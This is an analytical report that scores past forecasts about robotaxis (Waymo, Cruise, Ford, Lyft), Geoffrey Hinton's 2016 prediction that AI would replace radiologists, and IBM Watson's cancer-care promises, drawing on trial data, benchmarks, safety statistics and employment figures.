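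Like Musk's missed dates, the 18 misses are far from independent. If each prediction had had an even chance of success, the chance of all 18 failing would have been about one in 260,000. The executives much more likely shared one mistaken belief about how hard driving is. They also watched each other. Cendrowski remarked that Baidu's timeline would match Musk's, and GM presented its plan as a challenge to Waymo. An executive who said 2030 when competitors were saying 2020 would have had trouble explaining to investors why the company was so far behind.

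### Closures

Ford was among the first to admit that it had been too optimistic. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," its chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in early 2019, according to Emerj. But Ford kept the 2021 date and conceded only that the cars would have narrow uses within set areas. This was a smaller retreat than it sounded, because Hackett's predecessor had already described the car as one for a "predefined area".

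In 2017 Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving division to a start-up, Aurora. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, the year Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides. Ford had invested $1 billion in the start-up Argo AI to develop the software for its robotaxi. Argo closed in October 2022, and Ford said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

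GM's subsidiary Cruise came much closer. In 2019 Ammann, by then its chief executive, postponed the launch beyond that year because Cruise needed many more miles of testing and validation to show its cars were safe enough. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and then expanded to other cities. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged her tens of feet. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. GM suspended the service in 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

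Other companies now have small numbers of the kind of car that Ford promised. Amazon's Zoox runs level 4 taxis without a steering wheel in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla has its Cybercabs. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Zoox had expanded in San Francisco but that its service there was still not really available to the public.

### Waymo beside its own targets

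Waymo is by far the largest surviving robotaxi service in the US. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, up 50% from a year earlier, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. On 1 September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gave the total as 13 metropolitan areas but listed 14, and noted that San José would be the 15th. The fleet had at least 3,800 cars.

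The state data show that Waymo averaged about 1.4 million rides a month in all of California that quarter. California has roughly 2,100 of the 3,800 cars. If the others are equally busy, Waymo provides about 90,000 rides a day nationwide, or 9% of the million a day it spoke of in 2018. Herger's guess of about 4 million rides a month for the whole fleet is probably too high, because it assumes that the San Francisco area alone accounts for 1.4 million.

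Waymo's 2018 calculation was too optimistic about both the number of trips per car and the size of the fleet. A million trips a day with 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, a figure Route Fifty doubted at the time. Waymo's cars in California make about 24. Its fleet is also less than a fifth of the size it planned for the Jaguars alone, and it has retired the minivans. Strictly speaking, Waymo broke no promise, because it had said "up to 20,000".

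Waymo's fleet has roughly doubled each year since May 2025, when it had 1,500 cars. At that rate it will reach 20,000 in early 2029. Rides need to grow 11-fold to reach a million a day, which will take about six years if they keep growing by 50% a year. But September's weekly rides in California were only 8% above April's, and at that pace it will take about 13 years. Growth stalled over the summer partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May to the end of July after several safety incidents. Expanding to new cities may speed it up again. Either way, Waymo will probably meet the target at least ten years late.

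### Rare situations and the burden of proof

Even a level 4 taxi that avoids snow and unmapped roads will meet surprises. In November 2025 Brooks was receiving a delivery on his steep street in San Francisco. A nine-foot load stuck out from the back of the truck, and an empty Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze past while the delivery driver was working behind it. Brooks walked straight at the car until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning around, probably with help from a person at Waymo. A human driver would have understood the situation at a glance.

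A made-up example shows why such situations take so long to deal with. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles on average. It then meets an odd situation every 1,000 miles. If engineers teach it to handle nine-tenths of the kinds, it will still meet one it can't handle every 10,000 miles. Engineers also need to know which situations to work on. By May 2018 Waymo's cars had driven a little over 6 million miles on public roads since 2009. In this example, 55% of the kinds would not have come up even once in that distance.

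This is a serious problem for a forecast like Ammann's. Test cars meet common situations every day, so early progress is fast. The remaining situations are rarer and give engineers less to learn from, so the rate of change is likely to fall just as the cars start to look ready.

Companies must also show that their cars are safe, which takes a great many miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND worked out how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). People in the US were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower rate than this, and that they have driven $n$ miles without a death. If their true rate were $r$, the chance of such a clean record would be $e^{-rn}$, as for the Tesla taxis above. The company needs this chance to be no more than 5% at the human rate:

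$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r} = \frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A single death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Ford's 30 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would have needed 42 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's 6 million miles in 2018 provided almost no evidence about its cars' death rate, since even cars with ten times the death rate of human drivers would have had about an even chance of covering that distance without a death.

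No company had to pass this test before it could carry passengers, and Waymo opened to the public after driving a small fraction of the required miles. Crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence much sooner. At the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, the same formula requires only 1.5 million miles without a crash. Companies can also test in simulation, where Waymo had already driven billions of miles by 2018. The calculation therefore shows that nobody who promised a launch in 2019 or 2021 could have had direct evidence that the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, though it does not show that such a launch was impossible. Ammann's explanation for the delay in 2019 suggests that this lack of evidence mattered.

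### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. If its cars elsewhere drive as much, the whole fleet covers about 60 million miles a quarter and should get from 200 million miles in August to 275 million around the end of the year. That total will not settle how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A fair comparison has to treat such crashes the same way for human drivers and robots. Waymo has also changed its software and cars many times over those miles, so the earliest miles are weaker evidence about its current cars.

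The evidence on injuries is better. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's researchers are not neutral, but they used crash reports that companies must file with regulators, and small flaws in the comparison could not explain such a large difference.

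Waymo reported 201 minor collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. The estimate for human drivers is about 5, including unreported crashes, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. California's figure includes any contact, however slight and whoever caused it, while people don't record every scrape in a car park. Waymo's trend is more informative because the definition stays the same. Collisions fell from 291 in the previous quarter while mileage rose by 18%, and the rate was the lowest of the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable data.

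### Whether a car that asks for help is driverless

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. But the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote assistant, who viewed their camera images and responded, before they went ahead. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a rush of requests created a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and later changed the software so that the cars would operate more independently in a power cut.

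A situation that is rare for one car can thus affect a whole fleet in the same hour. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about 1,760 times a day. If a quarter of those 7,000 dark signals led to a request, the staff had to handle 1,750 requests from one city within hours, about as many as they handled in a day for the whole state in that later period.

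Brooks concludes that Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised, because it relies on three groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff tell cars what to do, and gig workers earn about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. He thinks this falls short of level 4 and weakens the business case, since a robotaxi was supposed to save the cost of a driver.

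SAE's definitions favour Waymo. They distinguish remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which the person gives advice but the car does all the driving. A level 4 car may receive assistance but must be able to reach a safe stop without help. The cars in San Francisco mostly stopped safely, though in very inconvenient places.

The figures for 2026 also weaken the economic objection. California's data show 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, though the count may omit advice given to a moving car. In January Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. Since nearly half of the miles were driven without a rider, a passenger probably experiences an assisted stop on about one ride in 50. At the same rate, a service with a million rides a day would have about 40,000 stops a day. If each stop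 took a staff member five minutes, about 420 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them, while a conventional taxi company would need tens of thousands of drivers. Sudden peaks in demand for help, such as those caused by power cuts and earthquakes, are harder to handle than this average workload. The rate per mile also did not improve between the second and third quarters, so the staff will have to grow with the fleet.

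It seems reasonable, then, to call Waymo's cars driverless, since nobody is watching the road on the car's behalf and ready to take over. But a forecaster who had in mind a fleet that needs no people to keep it moving was predicting something that has not happened yet. The choice makes a large difference to the size of the errors:

| Forecast | Signed error if remote assistance is allowed (years) | Signed error if it is not (years) |
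|---|---|---|
| Waymo: public self-driving service in 2018 | +2 | At least +8 |
| Baidu: commercial driverless cars in 2019 | +3 | At least +7 |
| GM: robotaxi fleets in 2019 | +3 | At least +7 |
| Ford: high-volume level 4 car in 2021 | At least +5 | At least +5 |
| Lyft: most rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | At least +5 | At least +5 |

For the first three, the average error is under three years with the looser definition and over seven with the stricter one. Ford's and Lyft's errors don't change, because the cars they promised are missing under any definition of "driverless". The looser definition makes sceptics' errors larger. Brooks predicted that a taxi service without drivers or fixed stops would not come to a major US city before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like one and arrived eight years early, but his forecast still stands if services that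 use remote assistance don't count as driverless.

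## Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists

On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton sat on a panel at a Toronto conference on machine learning and business, held by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten years" (Data Skeptic). He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans recalls that nobody on stage pushed back. In the video, Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, nods in agreement (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

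The remark combines three claims:

- AI will read medical images better than radiologists by October 2021, or by October 2026 at the latest.
- Hospitals will then not need radiologists.
- Hospitals should therefore stop training radiologists now.

Hinton's advice on training makes little sense without the claim about hospitals' needs, though he didn't state that claim explicitly. The ten years ended on 27 October 2026, so the claim about image reading can now be judged.

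He expected deep learning to win because it "can get a lot more experience" than a person, according to a slightly paraphrased version in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* The post's interpretation sets a much harder test than reading images well: by November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where regulations require a doctor.

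### One finding at a time

The first apparent confirmation of Hinton's prediction came in November 2017, when a team at Stanford University presented CheXNet, a neural network designed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team trained it on a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 others. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Neither the network nor the radiologists were given the patient's history or earlier scans, which a radiologist would normally use. The low scores also suggest that the radiologists often disagreed about what counts as pneumonia.

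Hinton's prediction came true about four years early if "do better than radiologists" means beating a few of them at spotting one disease on one kind of scan. Many such programs have followed. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

But radiologists look for many things at once. The writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes, explains that most of these programs answer a single question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. To cover even a modest part of a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them and know which to use for each patient. Several companies sell platforms that run many programs together, but these produce a list of separate answers, not a description of the whole image.

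This also weakens the reason Hinton gave. A network gets more experience than a person only if someone has collected and labelled enough images, and for many conditions nobody has. Jeff Chang, a doctor who now runs a radiology AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. If he worked 150 nights a year, he would have read over 200,000 studies in the decade he did this, about twice the number of X-rays in CheXNet's collection.

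### Breast screening in Sweden

A test on stored images is weak evidence of what happens to patients. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

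In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan, which is the usual practice in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

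The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if no other screening is due. Many are cancers that the screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed. AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12% is too strong, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

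The evidence that AI helped find cancers at screening is stronger. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that the radiologists' screen-reading workload was 44% lower.

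Those percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of about 80. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, about 82 against 93. Most of the additional cancers found with AI would apparently not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, since some would have become dangerous later, but others may have been so slow-growing that treating them did no good. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many were of each kind.

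MASAI is strong evidence for using AI in breast screening but only indirect evidence for Hinton's claim, because the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not measure how the program would have done alone. Gommers drew the modest conclusion that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical tasks, as quoted by AJMC, a health-care news site.

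### General models on hard cases

General AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, come closer to what Hinton described because one model can try to interpret any scan. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them in August 2025 on 50 difficult cases contributed by radiologists from several institutions. Each case had a single clear diagnosis that an expert could make from the image alone. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and the five models each had to name the most specific diagnosis they could. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point.

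| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro came out three months after the original test. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave it the same 50 cases, and it was the first model to beat the trainees. It averaged 57% in three further runs at a setting that let it reason for longer. It correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem after failing to locate the appendix reliably. The researchers wrote that progress was faster than many of them had expected.

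The researchers chose these cases because they were hard, so the scores do not measure how often a model would be wrong on routine scans. A radiologist also usually has more than one image and knows why the patient came in. The gap was much smaller on quiz cases from a 2024 radiology conference, where OpenAI's o1 answered 59% correctly and two senior radiologists got 58% and 66%, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*.

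In the summer of 2026, the same laboratory released RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that radiologists and models must now also state how confident they are. A correct answer at full confidence earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

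On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. It had been 32 points behind them on the original 50 cases, or 26 at its best setting. Since the model was essentially the same, the gap must have narrowed mostly because the cases and the radiologists were different. A single test may therefore be a poor measure of how close AI is to radiologists.

The new scoring also shows why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose two readers each get 120 of the 200 cases right at full confidence. The first is equally confident about the 80 wrong answers and scores 400. The second says "I don't know" in 60 of those 80 cases, is confidently wrong in only 20, and scores 1,000. A hospital could safely give the second reader a lot of work and pass the uncertain cases to someone else, but it would have to check everything the first one wrote. Many of the models behaved like the first reader, especially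 those that companies had trained specifically for medicine.

In an October 2026 study in *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan tested seven leading AI systems on 32 real patients' cases and found that the models stop analysing an image after the first finding. Such a model could identify a patient's broken rib but miss a small tumour. Every case included a feature known to mislead systems that rely on pattern matching, so the study is better evidence of how the models fail than of how often they fail.

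Chinese researchers may have come closest to what Hinton predicted. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a general medical imaging model from Alibaba, according to 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) described it as the world's first expert-level general imaging AI. An expert-level model a month before Hinton's deadline is some evidence that he was nearly right about image reading, although 新智元's headline begins "Hinton was wrong!"

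Knowable Magazine goes further and argues that Hinton was right, since radiologists now have an AI colleague that matches or exceeds their performance. This is fair for particular tasks. But AI had clearly not outperformed radiologists across the whole range of scans they read by 2021, so the signed error of the five-year date is at least +5 years. The ten-year date has probably been missed too, but it has only just passed, and the models in RadLE 2.0 are already several months old. If a newer model beats radiologists across the whole range next year, the ten-year date will have been wrong by only a year.

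### Where AI reads alone

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, a program that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they show nothing abnormal. It leaves all other X-rays to people, much as a level 4 taxi drives itself only under certain conditions.

Such uses are still rare. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The company Harrison.ai has built a model that drafts whole reports from images, earlier scans and the patient's details. Its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that general models passed none of the company's mock radiology exam papers. Harrison.ai has an interest in showing that specialized models are better, but it also said in July 2026 that no country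 had approved its own models for clinical use.

### Jobs, pay and vacancies

Hinton's implied claim that hospitals would not need radiologists has proved much less accurate. The most quoted example is the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where the number of radiologists has grown by 55% since 2016, from about 260 to over 400. The clinic also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Hinton's prediction spurred the radiology department to set up a team to assess AI tools, with the goal to "make us better".

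As a famous hospital, Mayo may have grown partly by attracting patients and staff from elsewhere, so the national figures are more informative. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. Official US projections show a further 5% growth from 2024 to 2034, and the American College of Radiology expects 26% over the next 30 years. These rates are slow, and both projections are well under 1% a year.

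Pay and vacancies suggest that hospitals would hire more radiologists if they could find them. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans quotes an average income of $520,000 from a slightly earlier survey, 48% more than in 2015. In May 2026 US employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for over 60 days.

The shortage extends to the people who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. Jones helps run a programme that trains technologists and so has a reason to stress the shortage. Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images, and a lack of technologists is weak evidence about whether AI could replace those doctors.

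A forecast in 2016 that the number of radiologists would stay the same would have been off by only about 10%. A forecast of steady growth would probably have been closer.

### Why better reading did not remove the job

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Diagnosis takes about a third of their time, according to Gans. They also oversee examinations, decide whether a scan is the right one for the patient, discuss results with other doctors, and teach. Some carry out procedures, such as guiding an instrument through a blood vessel while watching it on a screen.

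A simple formula shows how this protects the job. Let $s$ be the share of working time that radiologists spend reading, and suppose that AI makes reading $k$ times as fast. Reading then takes $s/k$ of the old working time, and everything else still takes $1-s$. If the volume of scans changes as well, the labour needed, compared with the original amount, is

$$\text{labour needed} = \text{volume} \times \left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}\right]$$

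If radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI doubles their reading speed, each scan needs $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$ times as much labour as before. Hospitals could do the same work with a fifth fewer radiologists. But if they also do 25% more scans, the total labour is $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$ times what it was, so they need as many radiologists as before.

Both numbers are realistic. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to *Journal of the American College of Radiology* figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The 44% cut in screen reading in MASAI corresponds to a speedup $k$ of about 1.8. *AI Model Cuts Radiologist Scan Reading Times in Half* (Yesil, 2026) describes a program that more than halved reading times for both junior and senior radiologists. The table shows how much the volume of scans would have to grow to keep the number of jobs the same.

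| Share of time spent reading | Speed-up | Labour per scan | Growth in scans that keeps all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 times | 0.80 | 25% |
| One third | 1.8 times | 0.85 | 17% |
| One third | 2 times | 0.83 | 20% |
| One third | AI does all the reading | 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | 2 times | 0.55 | 82% |

Even if AI took over all reading, only a third of the work would disappear. If the number of scans kept growing at the recent rate of about 3% a year, it would make up for the loss in about 13 years. The last row, by contrast, describes a radiologist who does little except read, as Chang did on night shifts, and whose job depends much more on how fast AI improves.

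The formula assumes that all other work grows in step with the number of scans, which is doubtful for teaching. It also treats volume as independent of speed, but doctors order more scans when scans are faster and cheaper. Hinton has since listed this elasticity of demand for health care among the things he failed to consider. However, ageing populations and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand even without AI.

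AI has probably saved less labour so far than these examples suggest. A program that halves reading time in a study may work on only one kind of scan. Chang's company sells software that writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports and saves radiologists close to an hour per shift, or about 10% of a ten-hour shift. In the UK, demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the number of radiologists grew by 4.7%, according to Royal College of Radiologists figures in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. If AI had already made radiologists much faster, they could easily have handled the extra demand.

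One reason is that programs often work less well outside the hospitals where their makers developed them, because scanners, settings and patients differ. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI can match experts at finding prostate cancer in several countries, but that its performance collapses at hospitals with poor scans. A hospital therefore has to test a program on its own patients before relying on it, and keep radiologists who can tell when it is failing.

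Liability, regulation and payment rules also slow the adoption of AI in radiology. It is unclear who is responsible if an AI misses a tumour. Gans notes that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program may harm patients in every hospital that uses it, while a careless radiologist harms only some. A company that retrains its program must get it approved again. As long as Medicare requires a doctor's final reading, a US hospital that stopped employing radiologists would lose a lot of its income, however good the AI was.

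These rules are only part of the explanation, because a second reader can be useful even when the first one is better. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans while radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50 and the radiologists miss 100. If they tend to miss different ones, the radiologists find about 45 of the 50 that the AI missed, and together they miss only about five.

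In practice the gain is smaller, because some nodules are hard for everybody and a radiologist has to know when to overrule the AI. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms after seeing wrong AI predictions. Radiologists who accept every AI prediction add cost without catching its mistakes. The case for keeping a human reader therefore depends on how well the radiologist and the AI work together, and it will weaken if AI stops making errors that a person would catch.

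### The advice to stop training

Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school, so following Hinton's advice to stop training them would not reduce the supply until years later. If US hospitals had taken no new trainees from 2017, no new radiologists would have qualified from about 2022. In 2025 they offered 1,208 training places, a record and 4% more than in 2024. Five missing classes of that size would have left the country with about 6,000 fewer radiologists by the end of 2026, on top of the existing shortage.

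The long training also explains why the advice seemed sensible to someone who was sure of the forecast, because a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified just as AI was expected to take over. But Hinton allowed that this might take ten years, which would have given the doctor several useful years of work. Training too few radiologists was also a more serious risk than training too many, since patients would have waited longer for diagnoses and the shortage could not have been fixed quickly. A surplus would have left some doctors looking for another specialty.

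There is some evidence that fear of AI put students off radiology. In a 2020 survey of 484 medical students in the UK, 49% said that AI made them less likely to consider a career in the field. The survey did not separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of other things they had heard about AI, and their later choices may differ from their answers. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she still worries about students being discouraged, but also described radiology as one of the most competitive fields to enter. Hospitals offered a record number of training places in 2025, so any deterrent effect on US training does not seem to have been large. However, the number of places mostly reflects what hospitals want and can pay for. Applications would be a more direct measure of students' interest.

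Training may need to change even if it continues. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that a doctor can't safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Jones worries that AI will absorb the routine work on which beginners used to learn. A Polish colonoscopy study described by The Decoder gives some reason for concern about experienced doctors too. Once doctors were used to working with AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and finding growths during a colonoscopy is different from reading a scan. If the same thing happens in radiology, though, hospitals will have to make sure the people who check the AI keep practising without it.

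### Hinton's correction

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his prediction and had meant only image analysis, Stempniak reports. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret scans together, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

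This is a fair description of image analysis, where AI has steadily taken on more of the work and its performance on hard cases rose quickly in 2025. But Hinton was also wrong about the direction of employment, since the number of radiologists went up. Narrowing the prediction to image analysis doesn't justify his advice about training, because whether to train radiologists depends on the whole job.

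Hinton's correction also changes the predicted outcome, as well as the date. In 2016 he described a profession that was about to fall off a cliff, while in 2025 he described one that would become more productive. The new prediction has no deadline, like Tesla's claim that self-driving is late but coming.

Gans and his co-authors made a better forecast in their 2018 book, *Prediction Machines*. They found Hinton's forecast about diagnosis convincing, but they examined radiologists' work and listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them. Langlotz was also close to right when he replied to Hinton, almost ten years ago, that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. Neither forecast relied on a better estimate than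 Hinton's of how fast neural networks would improve.

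## IBM Watson and the promise to transform cancer care

The day after Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, IBM ran an advertisement about using it in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, was urging his colleagues to be careful what they promised. He had designed the machine to recognize patterns of words and predict quiz answers, and he thought it might fail a second-grade reading test, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). "It wasn't the marketing message," Ferrucci recalled. He left IBM the following year.

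### What IBM promised

IBM started with cancer, making agreements in 2012 with two leading cancer hospitals, MD Anderson in Houston and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer". Manoj Saxena, who ran IBM's Watson business, said in the same announcement that Watson would help doctors choose the best treatments and give researchers evidence "to advance novel discoveries".

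That month IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told her executives that Watson should be earning $10 billion a year within ten years. IT Business Edge, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that Watson's total revenue up to then was under $100 million. Even if all of that had come in a single year, revenue would have had to grow by almost 60% a year for a decade to meet Rometty's target.

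Rometty was just as confident in public. "Our moonshot will be the impact we will have on health care," she told the interviewer Charlie Rose in April 2015, adding that she was "absolutely positive about it" (Business Insider's *This is CEO Ginni Rometty's biggest hope for IBM*). In June 2017 she said on television that Watson would reach 20,000 cancer patients by the end of the year. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, she also said IBM would be able to "diagnose and treat 80 percent of what causes 80 percent of the cancer". She probably meant the more modest claim IBM executives were making that year, that Watson would soon offer advice on 12 types of cancer, which together make up 80% of the world's cases.

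IBM expected health care to be a $200 billion market over the next several years and Watson's largest opportunity after financial services. The company needed a new source of growth because its total revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row.

| Said | Promise | Promised for | Outcome | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2011 | Physician's assistant | About 2012 | Watson for Oncology on sale from about 2014 | +2 |
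| Oct 2013 | $10 billion a year (internal goal) | 2023 | IBM did not publish Watson's revenue | Unknown |
| Oct 2013 | Treatment adviser for MD Anderson's doctors | No date | Shelved in 2016, never in clinical use | Cannot be scored |
| Apr 2015 | "Change the face of health care" | No date | IBM sold the business in 2022 | Cannot be scored |
| June 2017 | Watson reaches 20,000 cancer patients | 2017 | At least 42,000, by IBM's count | 0 |
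| 2017 | Advice on 12 cancers | 2017 | 13 cancers by July 2018 | 0 or +1 |

IBM did best on its promises about how many patients it would reach. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes a statement that IBM's cancer products had supported the care of over 84,000 people by July 2018, almost twice as many as at the end of 2017. The figure of 42,000 patients for the end of 2017 follows from this statement. But these figures don't measure whether the patients did any better, and IBM never gave a date or a number for improving their outcomes.

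### How Watson for Oncology worked

Watson for Oncology was the product that came out of the agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published a long investigation of it, which Scientific American reprinted. Based on Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a consultation went like this:

1. A nurse or doctor typed in the patient's details. If the hospital had linked Watson to its electronic records, the software could extract some of them itself, and a clinician then checked them.
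2. The user clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson", and the software applied what doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught it about patients of that kind.
3. It listed the possible treatments, with its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.
4. It searched the medical literature, part of which Memorial Sloan Kettering had selected, and attached studies to support the recommendation.
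5. The patient's own doctor decided what to do.

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

The literature therefore had no influence on which treatments Watson recommended. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, noticed that for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a type of drug he normally used only when it had spread there. The study it attached as evidence was about patients whose cancer had spread. Watson could not explain the choice, because the recommendation and the study came from separate sources.

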